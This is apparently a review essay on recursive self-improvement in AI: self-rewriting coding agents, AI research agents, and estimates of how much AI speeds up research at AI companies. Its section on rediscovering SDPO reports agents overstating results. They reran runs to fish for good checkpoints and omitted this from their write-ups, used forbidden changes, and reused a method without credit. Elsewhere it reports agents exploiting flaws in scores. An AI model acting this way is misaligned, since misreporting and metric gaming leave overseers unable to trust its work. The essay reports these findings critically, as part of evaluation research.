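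Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. DGM gained the ability to view selected lines of a file and to replace one passage instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model pick the best. The changes also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the run, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score.

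Zhang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. In one version, only the original agent made edits, and progress soon levelled off. Another version had no archive and each new agent replaced the last, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than either version on both benchmarks. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and required a large amount of paid access to language models.

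*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls DGM the first practical Gödel machine based on a large pretrained model. That description is generous, because DGM has none of the theoretical Gödel machine's guarantees and cannot change how it picks parents, manages the archive or tests new agents.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) drops this assumption. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' scores with the best scores among their descendants. For DGM's scores, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For SICA's scores, it was 0.444 and 0.274 on the same benchmarks.

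An agent's own score can mislead because it doesn't measure how easily the agent can be improved later. A specialised trick may solve a few more tasks but leave the code harder to extend, while a better system for recording past failures may solve no extra tasks today but help with every later edit.

Part of the mismatch, however, comes from how the researchers measured it. The original agent usually has one of the lowest scores, but every other agent descends from it, including the best one in the run. Other early agents have a similar advantage. Any successful run will therefore contain low-scoring agents with excellent descendants, whether or not those low-scoring agents were good editors.

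HGM scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks that all agents in the clade have solved, divided by the number they have attempted. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its children solve 8 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 24 of 40. A's clade scores 28% and B's scores 56%, so HGM would usually choose B as the next parent, even though A itself solved more tasks than B. Even when Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant, to avoid giving the answer away, this measure had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626.

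The choice is partly random. For each agent, HGM draws a number from a probability distribution based on the passes and failures of that agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide distribution, so HGM sometimes picks its agent despite poor early results.

HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. DGM gives each new agent a whole batch of tests, while HGM runs one test at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. HGM creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 8 agents after 32 tests and 64 after 1,024. At 60 tests per agent, 1,024 tests would cover only 17 agents.

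The link to the Gödel machine is a theorem about the true value of a clade, meaning the expected score of the final agent that it would produce by the end of the run. Suppose a machine has to keep either a parent or its modified child. It should keep the one that would lead to the better final agent, and the true clade values say which one that is. A machine that knew them could therefore make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof needs four assumptions:

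- Only the final agent's score matters, so the machine gains and loses nothing along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, and their expected results do not depend on when they take place or what happened before.
- The Gödel machine's proofs cost nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a fixed budget.

These assumptions remove most of what made the original problem hard, including the single lifetime and the computation spent searching for proofs. HGM also has no access to the true clade values, which depend on agents that do not exist yet, so it estimates them from past results. The theorem does not cover how accurate those estimates are. HGM is still closer to the theory than DGM, because its designers worked out what information an ideal machine would need and then tried to estimate it.

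In a comparison with cheaper language models, each system started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved two more tasks than DGM out of 60 on SWE-bench, a difference that could easily be luck. Its advantage in time is much larger, though some of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel.

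A longer run with 8,000 tests raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4% on all of SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 unfamiliar tasks from a related benchmark. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its initial version and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold running on the same model. They call the agent's design human-level, which seems fair for this benchmark, though it solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

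### Getting more from each test

Tests are expensive, so it helps to learn more from each one. In DGM and HGM, an agent usually plans an edit after looking at one failed attempt at a task. It can be hard to tell from a single failure whether the scaffold has a fault or the task was unusual. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of comparison to HGM's search. An agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the tree.

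If a failed task depends on six parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty, a random guess at the fault is right one time in six. If a second task fails because of the same fault but uses only two of those six parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this in a simplified model, which assumes that comparing failures points to the real cause. Real failures often have several causes, and a language model can misread them.

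With 200 tests and 24 new agents per run, the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) raised an agent's success rate on the SWE-bench subset from 68.3% to 78.3%, while HGM raised it to 73.3%. On the Polyglot subset, MGM raised the rate from 50.8% to 93.2%, and HGM raised it to 77.9%. The scaffold that MGM evolved on Polyglot also improved results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while HGM's scaffold reduced them to 13.3%.

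The results with parts of MGM removed are harder to interpret. MGM scored 79.7% on Polyglot without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across branches. The second score is lower than HGM's, even though HGM makes neither kind of comparison, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. MGM's 15-point lead over HGM on Polyglot is more convincing, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

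The SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight high-end GPUs, or about 32 GPU-hours for each new agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by scoring code edits before they run. If such a filter rejected half of all edits but only a tenth of the good ones, each test would yield 1.8 times as many improvements. But a filter that relied on the success of earlier edits could also reject unusual ones, including those that look bad at first but help later.

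### Eight days of unattended rewriting

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for machine learning research. The newsletter The Innermost Loop, in *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), presented it as the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. The paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed in September and describes two nested loops.

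In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling problem. It has a fixed budget in dollars and can see a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent proposes a change to the research agent's code. The system runs the changed agent on all the tasks, scores its solutions on hidden data, and keeps the change if the average score beats the best so far. The fixed budget prevents an agent from winning just by spending more, and the hidden data make it harder to win by fitting the public score.

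Over eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 changes and the system accepted seven. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four changes.

The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, including cautious, aggressive and simple ones, and favours those that have worked well. Every few steps it also tries a different style on its best solution, in case the current style has stopped helping. The original agent put its full history into every prompt, but the final one uses short summaries, which made prompts about 7 to 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for new attempts. One accepted change, a rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky scores, never affected which solution the agent chose.

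The improvements carried over to four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, and the final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. One involved improving a weather forecasting model, a kind of problem the run had never included. The agent also became less likely to exploit flaws in a score. In tests on GPU code, it did so in 32% of cases, down from 55%. The production agent did so in 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between the final and production agents is about three cases.

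The newsletter contrasted the eight days with two years of hand-tuning. But the eight-day run relied on that earlier work, because Weco's production agent, the product of those two years, proposed all the changes. The run shows that a good research agent can quickly improve a simpler agent until the simpler one outperforms it.

The production agent also ran the outer loop throughout, so accepted changes altered the agent being revised (x in Han and colleagues' equations) but not the agent revising it (φ). The run was therefore ordinary improvement by a fixed improver, although Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement. They do not claim that the process accelerates, and they say it is unclear which parts of the final agent account for its performance.

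### Do the improvers improve?

In DGM and HGM, every agent edits its own code, so it is hard to tell why an agent's children do well. The parent may be a skilled editor, or it may have passed on good code that almost any editor could have extended. Separating these explanations requires having different editors work on the same code.

DGM's experiment with a fixed editor suggests that later agents were better editors than the original. Progress levelled off when the original agent made all the edits and continued when later agents made them. This is to be expected, because the original agent could only replace whole files, and an agent that can change a single passage is better equipped to modify a large program. But this is one early gain from fixing a crude tool, and it does not show that each generation of editors improves on the last.

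In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. DGM uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents, combines the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies agents into a single program, and the agent can edit all of it. They first ran the system on two jobs: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting agents to a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

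For this test, the researchers froze the part that modifies agents and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds. They measured how much the best grader improved on the starting one, on a scale where 1 means agreeing with every human grade. They also transferred the two parts of the program separately:

| Transferred from the earlier jobs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
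| Task-solving part only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Agent-modifying part only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Experience on the earlier jobs had made the agent-modifying part better at its work. By contrast, agents from a version of DGM that people had adapted to the same two jobs had a median gain of zero. The hyperagents had added tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory of what had worked and why, both of which are useful for improving almost any program.

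The gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting grader scored zero because it did not give answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage of earlier experience also faded with time. When the agent-modifying part could keep changing, agents with earlier experience reached 0.64 after 200 rounds and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the system started from a good existing grader, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

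Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. Even so, their results are the best evidence that a coding agent can learn to improve agents, rather than to solve the test tasks.

In Weco's "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues studied the same question with agents that were already good. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the eight-day run and put it in charge of the outer loop. They compared it with the production agent, giving both the same code to improve and running each three times for 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied so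 much that the researchers called the result inconclusive. They considered a decisive test too expensive.

This is close to the matched comparison that Han and colleagues recommend, but it left out the simple agent that the eight-day run started from. A much worse result from that agent in the outer loop would have meant that the seven changes made the agent better at improving agents, while an equal result would have meant that they only improved its research on the test tasks. Three more runs could at least have given a first indication.

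The frozen language model limits all of these systems, since they rely mostly on it both to solve tasks and to plan edits. A better scaffold helps the model use its abilities but doesn't add new ones. Newer models have raised scores at least as much as self-rewriting has. MGM's starting agent, with a 2026 model, solved 50.8% of its Polyglot tasks before making any edits, whereas DGM, with older models, reached 30.7% on the full benchmark after 80 rounds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains the language model, but left this for future work because the training takes so much computing.

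## Agents that do machine learning research

Machine learning researchers improve the language models inside coding agents, and since 2024 several groups have built agents to do some or all of that work.

### Six steps of a project

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. A single project goes through roughly the same six steps, and agents are much better at some than at others:

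1. Choose a question. People still do most of this. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what agents write for the company's researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
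2. Form an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents' first hypotheses resembled those of experts. The agents had trouble finding new ones when the first ones failed.
3. Write the code. Agents now do much of this, but not all of it well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of OpenAI's complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.
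4. Run the experiments. Agents start training runs, fix the machines and watch for problems. The 79% in Udinmwen's title is their success rate at checking training runs.
5. Judge the results. A researcher about to join OpenAI told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI was not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.
6. Write it up. Agents can produce a complete, formatted paper with references, though experts found two recent ones very hard to follow.

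Anthropic describes a larger role for its agents. It estimates that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder. This figure is hard to interpret because choosing a project is one decision, while carrying it out may take hundreds.

### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, which joined all these steps into one pipeline. A language model proposed changes to a small machine learning program that people had written as a template, and searched published papers to see whether each idea was new. It then edited the program, ran the experiments, plotted the results and wrote a paper. Finally, an automated reviewer scored the paper by conference standards. The wiki article *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement* puts the cost at about $15 per paper.

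A low price per paper is useful only if enough of the papers are good. If one in 100 were worth reading, a useful paper would cost $1,500, and someone would also have to read the other 99. Joeran Beel and colleagues independently evaluated the system in 2025. They found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that it classed well-known techniques as new.

The second version, from 2025, needed no templates. It used a branching search, trying several versions of an experiment and developing the most promising ones further. Sakana submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at the ICLR conference, where reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI system. One, which reported a negative result, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the threshold for acceptance. Sakana withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

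This was a milestone for the pipeline but weak evidence about the quality of its research. Workshops accept weaker papers than main conferences do, and Sakana's researchers had picked the three manuscripts from a larger number. Review decisions are also partly random. Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments in which NeurIPS, another large conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three such papers will be accepted.

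Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Sakana opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The AI Scientist was not a self-improving system, because nothing it discovered changed the pipeline or the language model that ran it.

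### Where benchmark scores stand

Research benchmarks score results automatically, which avoids the randomness of peer review. RE-Bench, from 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven engineering problems under time limits. Agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had much longer. Since then, agents have beaten people on several tasks scored by a fixed metric. Examples listed by Kirgis and colleagues include using weak models to train stronger ones and AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent.

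In one current contest, agents change the optimizer used to train a small language model so that the model reaches a set loss in fewer steps. Build Fast with AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reduced the number of steps to 2,726, in runs of up to eight days on eight GPUs. This closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and a record that dozens of people had reached over months.

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from one week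 to about ten in a year.

Long tasks are scarce, so these estimates have become very uncertain. R&D World reports that one estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider the number robust, but it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

Agents score lower when they have to decide for themselves what to measure. FrontierML, a benchmark from November 2026, has 25 machine learning research challenges. Agents get 12 hours and access to high-end GPUs, and they design their own experiments and metrics. All five models in the first test fell short of the target (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026). Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. The best two averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later, none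 of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI also tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method as a baseline. They had to develop a better method for post-training, the stage in which a language model that can already predict text learns to do tasks well. They had no internet access, and neither had seen the human method.

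That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Reinforcement learning usually gives a language model a single number for each attempt. If the model writes a 40-line program that crashes, the reward is 0, which doesn't show which line was wrong. But the crash also produces an error message. SDPO adds this message to the model's input and has the model re-estimate the probability of each word in its program. With the message, the model will usually give the faulty word a lower probability. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without the message towards these better-informed ones, so the model gets some feedback on every word.

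Neither agent found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. However, it made training slower, and part of the gain came from changes that the task's rules didn't allow. At similar training times, the allowed changes achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have taken them from older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance typically shifts a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value, even if the method does nothing. Their working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left out its reruns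 entirely. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that these did little or came from earlier work.

This kind of misreporting makes the agents' work less useful, since a person has to check everything before using it. A self-improving system that accepted its own changes based on such reports would accumulate changes that had no effect.

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the test, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score, so besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble making a known idea work.

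The test covers one method in one area of machine learning. It is also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and many human projects with the same budget would have produced nothing as good. Fable 5's result may also have been affected by limits that, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately placed on the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The model's strong result in the optimizer contest suggests that these limits did not affect every research task.

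### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was how the "personas" of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers.

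Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the internet. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable final version.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the researchers who ran the test rejected the agents' two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, and criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. One agent had tried a few signals without success and then argued that no useful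 signal existed.

Most of what went wrong happened early. The agents began with ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to developing new ideas, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both used less than half of their language model budget.

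The agents did not change the direction of their research in response to feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so they reported their work more honestly, but the papers were no more interesting.

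Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The result was much the same, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, whereas the same model inflated its results in Epoch's test. This may be because only Epoch's task had a score to raise.

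The sample is only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably did not decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers rejected the papers too. The age of the models is a larger concern. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better ones.

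### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

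Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set, defined and measured this goal. OpenAI's claim is still believable, because the definition requires much less than the two tests of open-ended research did. A person chooses the task and can correct the agent along the way. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports later OpenAI figures that show agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

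Some agents have done larger jobs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly loose prompt, and OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Weco's agent similarly improved a simpler agent, but it changed a scaffold rather than a model's weights. Sol's work was not recursive, because Luna was smaller than Sol and did not take over the job of training models. Kirgis and colleagues note that Luna's 81-page system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, does not mention Sol's part in the work.

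The 2028 goal is an automated researcher that would also set its own questions, the first step of a project, and run experiments with less supervision (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has started to publish a set of measures to track progress. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists among them an "OpenAI ECI", apparently an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates how capable models are overall. Such an index cannot isolate self-improvement, because models also get better when a company buys more chips. The *Vals RSI Index*, from the testing company Vals AI, comes closer by scoring how well a model does the research needed to build the next one, from architecture to the selection of training data.

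### Why mathematics went faster

In mathematics, agents have done far more than an intern could. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A month later, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

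Strangely, such systems cannot write an acceptable paper on language model personas. Easy and reliable checking probably explains much of the difference, and it helps in two ways. The first is in training, where reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt and a computer can check a proof or a program automatically. As Newsroom America explains, automatic checking has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, but it is much harder to do for a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

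Checking also lets agents search by making many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 at a proof is correct, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten correct proofs, and a proof checker will identify them. Now suppose that one research paper in 1,000 is good, and that a reviewer recognises all the good ones but also passes 1% of the bad ones. From 10,000 papers, the reviewer will pass ten good ones and about 100 bad ones. Machine learning experiments fall between these two cases, because a training run produces a score, but the run can take many GPU-hours and the score is noisy.

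Several findings don't fit this explanation well. Epoch's task had an automatic score, and agents that already knew the answer still fell short. They had no need to search for an idea, so a lack of cheap checking can't have been the whole problem. Tests can also check most software, yet OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of the complex inference tasks. And in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers gave cheap and fairly accurate criticism that the agents failed to use. (Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.)

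The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI used thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, while each of the research tests gave a single system a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. More money would probably not have fixed the two papers, since the agents left much of their budget unspent, but some of thousands of independent attempts might have started better. Famous problems are also already well defined. Mathematicians had spent decades working out exactly what to prove, whereas a machine learning researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer.

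A variant of Epoch's test could separate some of these causes. Agents would look for a training method using models so small that each run took minutes, with enough repeats to average out the noise. Checking would then be quick and reliable, though not as certain as a proof. If agents then found methods as good as SDPO, slow and noisy experiments would be the main obstacle, and faster hardware would help to remove it. If they still failed, the obstacle would be how they choose and develop ideas, and more computing for experiments would help much less.

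## Measured speed-up inside AI companies

An agent that cannot write a good paper alone may still save a researcher hours every day. To measure the total effect of such help, we can treat a whole AI company as the self-improving system. Its people, models and computers build the next model, which then helps build the one after that. Nearly everything in this system can change, including the training methods, code and staff, but people still choose the goals and decide which changes to keep.

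Companies publish many figures that seem to show whether each model makes them better at producing the next. Some measure how much of the code AI writes, while others measure how much time AI saves on a task or how fast the models improve.

### Code, time and progress

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to count. At Google, it rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that engineers merge into the company's codebase, Tom's Hardware reports.

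These shares are a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a day by hand. If AI now writes 900 of those lines, its share is 90%. If people still write 1,000 lines and AI adds 9,000, its share is also 90%, but the team produces ten times as much code. The share also doesn't show whether the code was worth writing.

Time saved on a task is more informative, but the overall speed-up also depends on how much of the work that task makes up. If coding takes half of a researcher's 40-hour week and AI makes it eight times as fast, the week's work takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

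The pace of capability progress is how quickly new models get better. It depends on computing power as well as labour, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day still has to wait for chips to run them. AI R&D acceleration is this pace divided by what it would be without AI's help. Nobody can observe the same company working without AI, so every estimate of the acceleration is indirect.

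### From eight times the code to faster research

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. It added that this was almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out how large the true gain was, using a standard formula from economics:

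research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This is more than the 1.8 in the earlier example because, in the formula, researchers can replace other work with code that is quick to write. They might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa varied how easily one kind of work could replace the other and found that the result barely changed.

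The quality of the code matters more. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote more lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4 times. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain in research output falls to 1.8–2.1 times. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree.

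To convert researchers' output into the pace of research, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up equals the gain in labour to the power 0.55 times the gain in computing to the power 0.45. With computing held constant, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. The exponents are guesses, but the calculation shows how code output could grow eightfold while research becomes less than twice as fast.

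### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Controlled trials give companies reason to be cautious about asking staff how much AI helps instead of doing these calculations. In an early trial at Google, described in DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?*, developers with AI took an average of 96 minutes to build a logging service, compared with 114 for those without it. After adjusting for differences such as experience, the researchers estimated a 21% gain in speed, with a wide margin of error.

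METR's 2025 trial had the opposite result. Open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took about 20% longer on average with AI, but the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

This result is out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do, because the tools have improved greatly since the trial. Kwa attributes part of the mistaken belief to inexperience with them. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down.

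METR's later data point to real gains but don't measure them well. According to Kwa, engineers and researchers surveyed by METR reported an average gain of about a factor of two. METR could not check this with a new trial because too many developers preferred to work with AI. If the people who benefit most refuse to work without it, a trial on everyone else will understate the benefit. The remaining evidence is mostly self-reports, which the first trial had called into question.

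Self-reports can also mislead even when AI does save time. Suppose AI takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken 25 hours by hand. The person using the AI may report a 25-fold gain, but nobody would have spent 25 hours on that dashboard, and it may be worth barely more than the hour it took.

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a true fourfold gain in labour as very unlikely. AI's help would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding.

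*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack was a factor of 12 by October. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

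### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a much closer look from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

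The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark results. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
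|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR's overall judgment draws on evidence beyond the index and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

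Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models fit that explanation less well. METR dated each of them by the day most employees could start using it.

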